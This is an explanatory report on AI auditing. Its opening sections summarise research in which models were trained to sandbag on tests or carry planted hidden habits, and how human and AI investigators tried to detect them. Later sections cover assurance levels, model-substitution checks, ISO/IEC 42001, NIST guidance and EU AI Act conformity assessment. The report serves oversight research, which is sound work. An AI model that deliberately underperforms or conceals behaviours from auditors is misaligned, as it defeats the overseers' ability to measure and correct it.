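In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at AISI prepared five models for a second team to audit. Two were sandbagging, which means they hid what they could do by scoring below their ability on some tests, and so appeared less dangerous. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. The second team had 160 working hours to tell them apart, using transcripts, varied prompts and measurements of the models' activations. It judged one model correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing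 one of the sandbaggers.

The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and judged two of the five correctly, slightly worse than coin tosses would do on average. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team still struggled to tell which ones had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove sandbagging before a test. An auditor who has permission to train a model can therefore measure how dangerous it is without having to work out whether it was sandbagging.

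Both experiments relied on small groups of people, who can't repeat a search once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to examine. Each had one of 14 planted habits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

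With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the habit in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which didn't need access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the investigator slightly worse on those trained most thoroughly against confessing. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led some to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these.

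This weakens the claim that access to the internals always makes an audit better, but it doesn't show that black-box access is enough. The most successful tools let the investigator bypass the chat format, and an auditor would need the developer's help to do that. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often got useful evidence from a tool but drew the wrong conclusion. A stronger AI model or a human specialist might do more with the same evidence. A real auditor also could not submit ten guesses if nine of them were false accusations.

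Depth of access alone is a poor measure of an audit's quality. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should publish what access they had and what methods they used, because nobody can interpret the result without that information.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are a way to report this. Each level combines a length of time, a degree of access and a set of methods. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word. The last column gives their January 2026 estimates of when each level would be feasible.

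| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some filters on or off; output probabilities; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attacks on safeguards; some interviews | Most of what the company says, including about its other systems | Already |
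| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; records of computer use; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; looking for sandbagging; checking that audited and deployed models match | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any record, system or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring; study of the internals; review of major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
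| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and visits to sites at short notice | Checks on the hardware; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break long-used cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The estimates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. AAL-2 also depended on investment in agreed methods and in ways of protecting trade secrets. These dates are estimates of when auditors could do such audits, and a company would still have to agree to be audited.

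The biggest change comes between the second and third levels. An AAL-2 auditor can catch carelessness, such as a company skipping its own release checks or publishing only its favourable test results, but could miss determined fraud. An AAL-3 auditor should be able to catch most concealment, including a major training run that the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues took the idea for AAL-4 partly from arms control, and suggest that it might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

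Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a frontier developer but too high for most companies that sell hiring software. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that people in some other fields would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit.

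The scale is useful because it requires the auditor to state what remains unchecked. But it combines the breadth of an audit with the confidence it supports. An auditor who can only query a system can be almost certain of a narrow finding, such as Face++'s error rate on 1,270 photographs in May 2017, yet a reader who saw only the label "limited assurance" might wrongly discount it.

### The audited model and the deployed one

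The model an auditor tests may differ from the one customers use. The company might be cheating, or the public version may have changed since the auditor received a copy. Sometimes the auditor needs a different version, such as one without safeguards. The report then has to explain how that version relates to the public one.

Brundage and colleagues include several remedies in their higher levels, including a comparison of the two models' statistical "signatures" at AAL-2. A language model's output is partly random, but the probabilities of different words are characteristic of the model. Suppose the audited copy finishes a certain sentence with "blue" 30% of the time and the public service 36% of the time. With 100 answers from each, chance alone could produce a gap of 13 percentage points, so the auditor could conclude nothing from the 6-point gap. With 2,000 from each, chance would rarely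 produce a gap of more than 3 points, so the auditor could conclude that something differs. An auditor would use many sentences to make the check more sensitive.

The difference might only be a new instruction that the company has added to the start of every conversation, so the auditor would have to ask the company about it. The check also fails if the company recognises the auditor's account and sends that account's requests to the approved model. Auditors should therefore query the public service through accounts that the company can't link to them.

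Logs can show which version handled which request. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who altered an old entry would have to recalculate every later one, and the result would no longer match a copy the auditor had saved. This makes changes to existing entries detectable, but a company could still leave a secret model out of the log, so at the higher levels auditors would also compare the logs with records of what the company's chips did.

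In attestation, a protected part of the chip calculates a code from the loaded software and weights, and signs the code with a secret key. The auditor compares this code with one calculated from the audited model. Even a small change to the weights would produce a different code, so the check is much stricter than a statistical signature. Because the check works only if the chip is genuine, an AAL-4 audit would include taking some chips apart to look for tampering.

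For most audits in the near future, signatures seem the most practical remedy, since they require little from the company beyond the access it has already given. They would catch a careless substitution, but a company could probably still deceive its auditor on purpose until logs and attestation are more widely used.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Cen and Alur note that the more access an auditor has, the closer they are to being able to rebuild the system, and consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable secret. An auditor with several clients might carry ideas from one to another. Privacy law restricts the use of some data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Stolen weights would also endanger the public.

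Casper and colleagues reply that companies already trust their employees with such secrets, even though competitors regularly recruit them. That is a fair point about know-how, but an auditor's access adds to the risk from employees and doesn't replace it. Their stronger argument is that auditors seldom need to take anything away. They describe three kinds of protection, which a company can combine:

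- **Remote access.** The auditor sends an analysis to the company's servers, which run it on the model and return the results. The auditor can use most white-box methods without ever holding the weights.
- **Work on site.** The auditor examines the model in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.
- **Legal duties.** Contracts forbid disclosure, and regulators can punish auditors who misuse what they learn, as they do in financial auditing.

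Some results that look harmless would let a clever auditor reconstruct the weights, so the company needs a way to object to particular requests, and an independent party has to settle disputes. One proposal is to let auditors develop their analysis on a mock model, then submit the finished version to run on the real one. Working on site is more flexible but expensive, which favours large audit firms over university researchers. Under a contract, the company can seek penalties for a leak, but it can't make the leaked information secret again.

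The auditor's tests also have to be kept secret from the company, because a company that sees them can train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the auditor can't copy the model and the company can't see or influence the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined and protected areas on Nvidia chips, but as of January 2026 only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

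Other industries have simpler ways to share confidential documents. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may read the target's confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI company could likewise divide its secrets among several auditors, so that the one who checks the security of the weights never sees the training methods.

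In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but the AuditBench results give some support to the idea that good queries can work better than inspecting the internals. Those results have no bearing on safety records, incident reports or interviews, which are much less useful to a thief than the weights.

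Security concerns are therefore a good reason to keep the weights on the company's servers, but a weak reason to withhold a safety committee's minutes. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as auditors in other fields already do.

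## How technical standards turn principles into things an auditor can check

Statements of principle about AI rely on words such as "accurate", "fair" and "accountable". These words are hard to audit because a company and its critics may interpret them differently. A technical standard breaks them down into requirements that an auditor can compare with evidence. In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, top management shall assign someone to report to it on how well the company manages AI. An auditor can ask who that person is and read the latest report.

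### Five kinds of standard

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. In mid-2026, ISO's catalogue listed just over 40 published SC 42 documents and about 50 in preparation. Standards can serve five purposes in an audit, and SC 42 has at least one document for each.

| Function | Example | Content | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989 | Definitions of AI terms | Published in 2022; an amendment on generative AI is in draft |
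| Measurement and test methods | ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Ways to measure how well a model sorts things into classes | Published; a broader replacement is in draft |
| Product requirements | ISO/IEC 24970 | What an AI system should log | Final draft awaiting approval |
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Published in December 2023 |
| Rules for auditors | ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for bodies that certify companies under 42001 | Published |

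An auditor often needs several kinds of standard at once, for example to check whether a bank would notice its fraud detector getting worse. A management-system standard requires the bank to monitor performance, a test-method standard defines the error rate, and a logging standard covers the records needed to calculate it. A vocabulary standard helps the auditor and the bank's engineers mean the same thing by "AI system". None of these standards sets a maximum error rate.

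SC 42 is also working on ISO/IEC 42007, guidance for designing schemes to assess AI systems themselves. National standards bodies could comment on the draft until 3 November 2026, according to *International Standards on AI*, a page from OIML, the international body for legal metrology.

### Inside ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually called by its number, 42001, is the standard a company most likely means when it says its AI is "ISO certified". It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. CEN adopted the text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same numbers and titles as those in ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its procedures. The last column below gives examples of evidence an auditor might request.

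| Clause | What the company must do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role, whose expectations matter and which activities the management system covers | The written scope |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy, and the name of the person who reports to top management |
| 6. Planning | Set criteria for acceptable risk; plan how to assess and treat risks; set objectives | The criteria, and the reasons for accepting one particular risk |
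| 7. Support | Provide money, competent staff and properly kept documents | Training records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and treat the risks | A dated impact assessment for one product |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and hold management reviews | Minutes of the last review |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | One failure traced from discovery to remedy |

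Annex A lists "controls", which are measures that maintain or change a risk, such as a procedure for reporting concerns. Mohandas, writing for an association of women in cybersecurity, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. An unofficial index, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, gives the nine headings as policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. Annex B explains how to put the controls into practice.

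A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and records the decision in a "statement of applicability", with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. It can also add controls of its own. A vendor that builds hiring software on another company's model might leave out a control on acquiring training data because it doesn't train models. It would have a harder time justifying leaving out the controls on third parties, since its product depends on one.

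The statement of applicability is probably the most useful document for an outsider who wants to understand a certificate, because two certified companies can have quite different lists of controls and the certificate alone does not show the difference.

### What a certificate says about a model

A 42001 certificate means that a certification body has examined how an organisation manages AI and found that it meets the standard's requirements. Certification usually runs in three-year cycles, with a surveillance audit every year. The certificate doesn't mean that anyone outside the organisation has tested a model, and it sets no limit on how often a model may be wrong, biased or dangerous.

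The main reason is that clause 6 requires the company to have criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but lets the company write them. Suppose the vendor in the earlier example, whose hiring product put applicants with long employment gaps at the bottom of the list, never assessed that rule. An auditor could record a nonconformity. But the vendor might still conform if it assessed the rule, noticed that it would hurt women's chances and accepted the risk under its own criteria. The vendor's policy has to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so the vendor could not simply disregard discrimination law. However, a certification auditor would mostly check that the vendor had a process for identifying its legal duties and had followed it, rather than decide whether the vendor had broken the law.

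ISO/IEC also note that a control "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". For example, a company can assign a person to review every automated rejection, but that person can approve them all without reading them. An auditor may notice this if the records show two seconds per review, but might miss it by checking only that a reviewer exists.

Where an organisation is part of a larger one, the standard's requirements apply only to the part that the management system covers. A technology group could certify the division that sells its customer-service chatbot and leave out its research laboratory. Readers need to see the scope of the certification before they conclude anything about the whole group.

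The certificate still has some value, although it is not a test result. A certified company should be able to say which AI systems it runs within the certificate's scope, who is responsible for them and what it did after the last failure, which many companies would struggle to do. The records also help a later auditor who wants to test a model.

European Commission guidance says 42001's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the underlying problem. International standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. A biased tool that saves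 money and attracts no lawsuits could be a small risk to the organisation but a large one to the people it affects.

### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) covers many of the same topics as 42001, and people often mention the two together. It groups the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. For a particular system, the organisation then "maps" the context and possible harms, "measures" the risks and "manages" them. NIST also says a trustworthy system should work correctly and consistently, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and failures, and protect privacy. The organisation should be open about the system and answerable for it, be able to explain its outputs, and control harmful bias.

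The framework is voluntary guidance, and nobody can be certified against it as a company can under 42001. NIST (2026) distinguishes the guidelines that it and other agencies write from standards, which need consensus and the approval of a recognised body. An auditor can still use the framework as a source of questions. To check a company's claim to follow it, the auditor would first have to agree with the company on what counts as following it, and two auditors could easily settle on different criteria.

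NIST's framework is free, and the agency can revise it without a vote of national standards bodies, which also exposes it to politics. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A revision is in progress, so the framework may soon omit climate change, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires every organisation that follows it to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue.

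NIST has turned to narrower problems, many of them about measurement. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a 2024 supplement on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a supplement on critical infrastructure. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST's most recent draft, was released on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027 ("SI" is the federal government's current term for AI). Uplift is how much AI improves what people can do. An auditor would need a sound way to measure it before accepting a claim that a model gives novices no real help with making a weapon.

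Earlier in November, NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, with particular attention to agents. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August NIST also published a draft four-stage method for building an evaluation from an organisation's own objectives. NIST's list of recent work includes documents on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring systems after release. All of this is guidance, and much of it is still in draft, so for now an auditor can use the methods but cannot require a company to follow them unless a law or contract does.

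### From "appropriately accurate" to a test

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. According to the JRC brief, a standard on accuracy should help companies choose metrics and thresholds, measure accuracy reliably and report it.

A national hospital chain receives 50,000 applications a year from qualified nurses, and some from unqualified people. An AI tool reads the documents and rejects applicants who seem to have no valid nursing qualification. The chain has promised that the tool is "appropriately accurate".

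**The metric.** Nine in ten applicants are qualified, so a tool that accepted everyone would be right 90% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure. Wrongly accepted applicants do little damage here, because the chain looks everyone up in the official register before hiring them. Nobody looks again at the people the tool rejects. The chain therefore chooses the false rejection rate:

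false rejection rate = qualified applicants rejected ÷ all qualified applicants tested

The promise covers every qualified nurse who applies, including the one in ten who trained abroad and whose certificates look different. So the chain draws applications at random from the past year and uses the register to establish who was qualified. A score on a fixed set of old files may not be a good estimate for other applicants. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's publication on evaluation statistics makes the same distinction for language models: accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions can differ from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions, and evaluators need to calculate the two differently.

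**The threshold.** The value judgement enters here. At a limit of 2%, the tool may wrongly turn away 1,000 qualified nurses a year, and at 1% it may turn away 500. An experiment can measure the rate but can't determine how many wrongful rejections are a fair price for the staff time saved. Somebody also has to decide whom the limit protects. If the tool wrongly rejects 0.5% of nurses trained in the country and 10% of those trained abroad, the overall rate is 1.45%, and the tool meets a 2% limit while rejecting one foreign-trained nurse in ten. The chain settles on 2% for each group separately. (The choice of metric already involved a smaller judgement of the same kind, since it counts the harm to nurses and ignores the cost of checking unqualified applicants.)

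Under the sampling plan, the auditor tests 1,000 qualified applicants from each group and passes the tool only if it wrongly rejects no more than 12 in either. If the true rate of wrongful rejection in a group were 2%, the tool would wrongly reject 20 on average, and 12 or fewer less than 5% of the time. This limit protects applicants but puts the vendor at risk, because even a tool with a true rate of 1% would exceed it in a given group about one time in five. With 3,000 applicants from each group and a limit recalculated to match, that tool would almost always pass.

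The auditor writes down the tool's version, the date, how the sample was drawn, every wrong rejection, the threshold, the reason for it and who approved it. If there are 6 wrong rejections in the first group and 97 among the nurses trained abroad, the tool fails. With this record, another auditor can repeat the test and challenge the finding at any step.

A general standard could settle details such as the formula, the random sampling and the contents of the record, but probably not the 2% threshold. The JRC brief says it may be impossible to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and proposes requirements to ensure that companies can show their choices are appropriate. That is sensible for a standard that has to cover both exam marking and border control. But it also lets legislators who wrote "appropriate" leave the judgement to a committee, which can leave it to the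 company that profits from the tool. An auditor can then check that the company gave a reason for its threshold, but may have no basis for rejecting a bad one. A standard for one sector, or a regulator, could set the threshold instead.

### Immature measurements and slow committees

The nursing example was easy to measure because a register held the right answers, but no such register exists for much of what people want from general-purpose models. In early 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". SC 42's planned document on red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, was at an early stage in mid-2026. Lane's report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026), cites the agency's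 earlier finding that relatively few SC 42 projects had focused on measurement and that none dealt with measuring the effects of deployed AI on society.

This partly explains why management-system standards came first. A committee can agree that a company should have a procedure for testing its models long before anyone agrees on what the test should be. This order is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the procedure for the test. European committees are now drafting standards that focus more on products, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to national bodies for comment in May.

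Committees are also slow. The European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023, and the first one written for the Act appeared in July 2026. The JRC brief reported in 2024 that the work was slower than expected and that committees often struggled to agree on which new projects to start and what they should cover. In a later regulation, the European Union (2026) acknowledged that the delay had made compliance with the Act more burdensome than expected. SC 42's vocabulary dates from 2022, and its amendment on generative AI was still a draft four years later.

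NIST is trying to speed up the writing of standards with "zero drafts". It collects suggestions from anyone interested, writes a nearly complete text and hands it to a standards body as a starting point. The pilot began in March 2025. By July 2026 NIST had released a first public draft on documenting models and datasets, but the one on testing was still an outline. Formal committee work comes after the zero drafts, so it is too early to say whether the method saves time.

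### Who can read the standards, and who writes them

Many standards cost money. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a 34-page overview of how to test AI systems, sells for about $243. Even drafts can be expensive. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft EN 18286, starts at €149.80. An AI company will hardly notice such sums, but they might matter to a rejected job applicant, a local journalist or a small charity, who would need several documents because standards refer to one another. Sales help pay for the standards bodies' work, so free access would require another source of money. Still, it is awkward that the public has to pay to find out what a certificate means when a company cites it to reassure them.

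The dispute over who writes the standards is more serious. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, complained to the EU's Ombudsman that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies", and wanted the experts' affiliations published. The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. It said its officials observe the meetings and review the finished texts, and that CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. But when the group had earlier asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, its officials said they had no documents showing them.

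Without that information, outsiders can't verify how dominant industry is or easily check the Commission's assurances about balance. Publishing the affiliations seems a modest request. Companies will probably supply many of the experts anyway, because they employ the people who know how the systems work and can pay them to attend meetings. That matters less for some decisions than for others. An engineer from a software company may be the best person to design the sampling plan in the nursing example, but has no special authority to decide how many nurses the tool may wrongly reject.

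### What auditors do without a standard

New York's experience with bias audits is a good argument for standards. The city defined the impact ratio, but auditors still calculated it in different ways, which a detailed test method could have prevented. Lam and colleagues also had to write their own criteria for audits under the same law. When every auditor invents its own criteria, a company can choose the auditor whose criteria it is most likely to meet.

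Lane lists comparable measurement among the intended benefits of AI standards, along with shared terms and norms for governance that help organisations with few resources. A standards body can also replace an outdated test without asking a legislature to amend a law. Standards committees are slow, which reduces this advantage, but a legislature would have to find time for the amendment and would need much of the same technical advice.

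No one yet knows how much AI standards improve the products people use. Lane found no shared method for measuring whether standards achieve their goals. She suggests comparing organisations affected by a standard with similar unaffected ones, before and after the standard is introduced. For 42001, that would mean checking whether certified companies' AI systems have fewer or less serious failures than those of similar uncertified companies. Lane also notes that governments can use standards to keep foreign competitors out of a market.

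## Standards and conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, authorities must presume that a company following certain technical standards has met the legal requirements those standards cover. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this legal effect. The Act also requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, and in most cases the company can carry it out itself.

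A system is high-risk if it is intended for one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. AI that serves as a safety component in a lift, a medical device or another product covered by the safety laws in Annex I can also be high-risk. Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the earlier CV-ranking example, the provider is the software vendor.

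Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for the system itself, covering risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system. These articles are written in general terms. EU lawmakers have regulated product safety this way since 1985, setting "essential requirements" and leaving the technical details to European standards bodies.

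### How a private standard gains legal effect

The European Commission started the process in May 2023 by asking CEN and CENELEC for AI standards. It amended the request in 2025, after the Act had become law. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and quality management.

The two bodies had already set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. In February 2026 the European Commission had seven officials registered as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The observers explain the law and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote and do not write the text. Once the committee has a complete draft, the national bodies open it to public comment and then normally hold a formal vote.

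A standard that passes this vote is still a private document, and the Commission next checks it against criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The standard should be consistent with EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce. The Commission ran a trial check of all the drafts in February 2025, in which about a dozen officials found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

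If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then has legal effect as a harmonised standard. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

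The European Commission explains that this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If a provider has followed the relevant standard, the authority has to show that the system breaks the law anyway. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it has to demonstrate by other means that its system complies. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as in the earlier example of a model that gave between two and nine harmful answers in 100.

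### EN 18286, the first standard to get through

The quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, was the first to complete the process. National bodies finished voting on it on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission's part therefore took about three months, and the whole process almost three and a half years.

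A harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to satisfy. For EN 18286, the relevant requirement is Article 17. It lists thirteen things a provider's quality management system must have, including procedures for controlling design changes, testing the AI system before and after release, managing data, monitoring products in use and reporting serious incidents.

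If the hiring vendor adopts the standard and its procedures for design changes work, someone should have to record the rule about employment gaps, test its effect and approve it. But the standard does not specify how far women's chances may fall before the vendor has to drop the rule.

EN 18286 also leaves out the requirements for the system itself. A vendor that follows it fully gets no presumption that its tool is accurate, that its data are suitable or that recruiters can oversee it properly. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include risk management, but having a procedure is easier than identifying the right risks. Separate standards are supposed to cover these matters.

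The presumption of conformity may not cover Article 17. Article 40 refers to the requirements for high-risk systems in Section 2 of Chapter III, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's 2025 request for standards also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Yet the Commission has treated Article 17 as a requirement that a harmonised standard can satisfy, and a 2026 amendment to Article 40 mentions a presumption for Section 3 as well. The Commission's broader reading will probably prevail, but a court could take the text more literally.

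EN 18286 also fits one item on the Commission's checklist badly. Under that item, requirements should cover a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, but a quality management standard is mostly about the company. That was hard to avoid, because Article 17 imposes a duty on the company. The first standard cited under the Act therefore has the same main limitation as ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in saying that "This standard changes everything", because the standard sets no performance level for any product.

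Once the European Commission cites a harmonised standard, its text should at least be easier to get. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose the standards it has cited. A rejected applicant who would have had to buy the draft should therefore be able to ask the Commission for the final text.

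### Most providers assess themselves

Article 43 of the EU AI Act sets out two main routes for assessing high-risk AI systems, internal control and assessment by a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under an EU law. Most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III follow the internal control route, which involves no outside assessor.

| Type of system | Examples | Who assesses it |
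|---|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2 to 8 | Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Annex III, area 1 (biometrics) | Remote face recognition, emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | Medical devices, lifts, toys | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |
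| Products under Annex I, Section B | Cars, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery | Decided by the product's own law; most of the AI Act does not apply directly |

The hiring vendor would use internal control, which is a first-party check. Its staff verify that the quality management system satisfies Article 17, examine the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirm that the actual design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the evidence unless an authority asks for it.

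New York City's law is stricter on this point because it requires an independent auditor for the same kind of product, which EU providers will assess themselves. But the New York auditor only has to calculate selection rates and impact ratios, while the EU provider has to consider data quality, human oversight, security and much else.

In the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers explained that existing certifiers had experience with product safety, but that most Annex III systems pose different risks. They therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Their concern was reasonable, since a body that knows how to test lifts may know little about checking a hiring tool for bias. The Commission can later extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III areas without a new law.

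When a notified body assesses a biometric system, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can get full access to the training and test data where this is relevant and necessary. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must run its own. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means of checking have failed, whereas Casper and colleagues would make this white-box access routine for high-stakes audits. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, during which the body periodically audits the quality management system.

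On either route, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning, its provider does not need a new assessment for changes it planned and documented at the start.

### Late standards and the need for an outside assessor

The shortage of standards also affects who assesses a system. A company that sells emotion-recognition software may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements for the system. EN 18286 does not cover those requirements, so the company needs a notified body until other standards are available.

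Manufacturers of some ordinary products face a similar restriction. Certain safety laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirmed that manufacturers keep this option when they add a high-risk AI component. But they can use it only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. A manufacturer that could assess a product without AI may need an outside assessor for the version with AI, simply because JTC 21's standards are late.

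### How many notified bodies there are

The number of notified bodies that member states have designated under the AI Act is unclear. The European Union gave no figure in the 2026 regulation, though it attributed part of the burden on companies to delays in setting up national systems for conformity assessment. The regulation also introduced the list of codes that member states must now use to specify which kinds of AI a body may assess. Because that list has been in force only since July 2026, the number of designated bodies is probably small.

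As a stopgap, the EU lets bodies that already assess medical devices, lifts and similar products assess the AI in them, provided that certain aspects of their independence and competence have already been checked. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This avoids a shortage of assessors but lets some organisations assess AI before anyone has fully examined them for that job.

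The regulation makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of a biometric system if the company that built the system, or another in its group, also built the underlying general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. The Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and is paid directly by the company. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly.

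### Missed deadlines and the 2026 postponement

The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work. A draft that wins enough support at the public comment stage can now skip the separate formal vote. This saves time, but national bodies lose a chance to reject the final text. When the Commission cited EN 18286 a year later, the standards for the other nine areas were still in draft.

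As a fallback, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not match the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no harmonised standard on the subject cited in the Official Journal, and none likely to be cited within a reasonable time. A provider that does not follow a common specification has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

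In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was "concerned by the delay" but had no plans for common specifications. It said it might issue guidance instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its reluctance is understandable, because writing common specifications would require much of the expertise that JTC 21 already has. But guidance, unlike common specifications, does not give providers a presumption of conformity.

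The EU chose to postpone the law. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, the requirements for high-risk systems will apply as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

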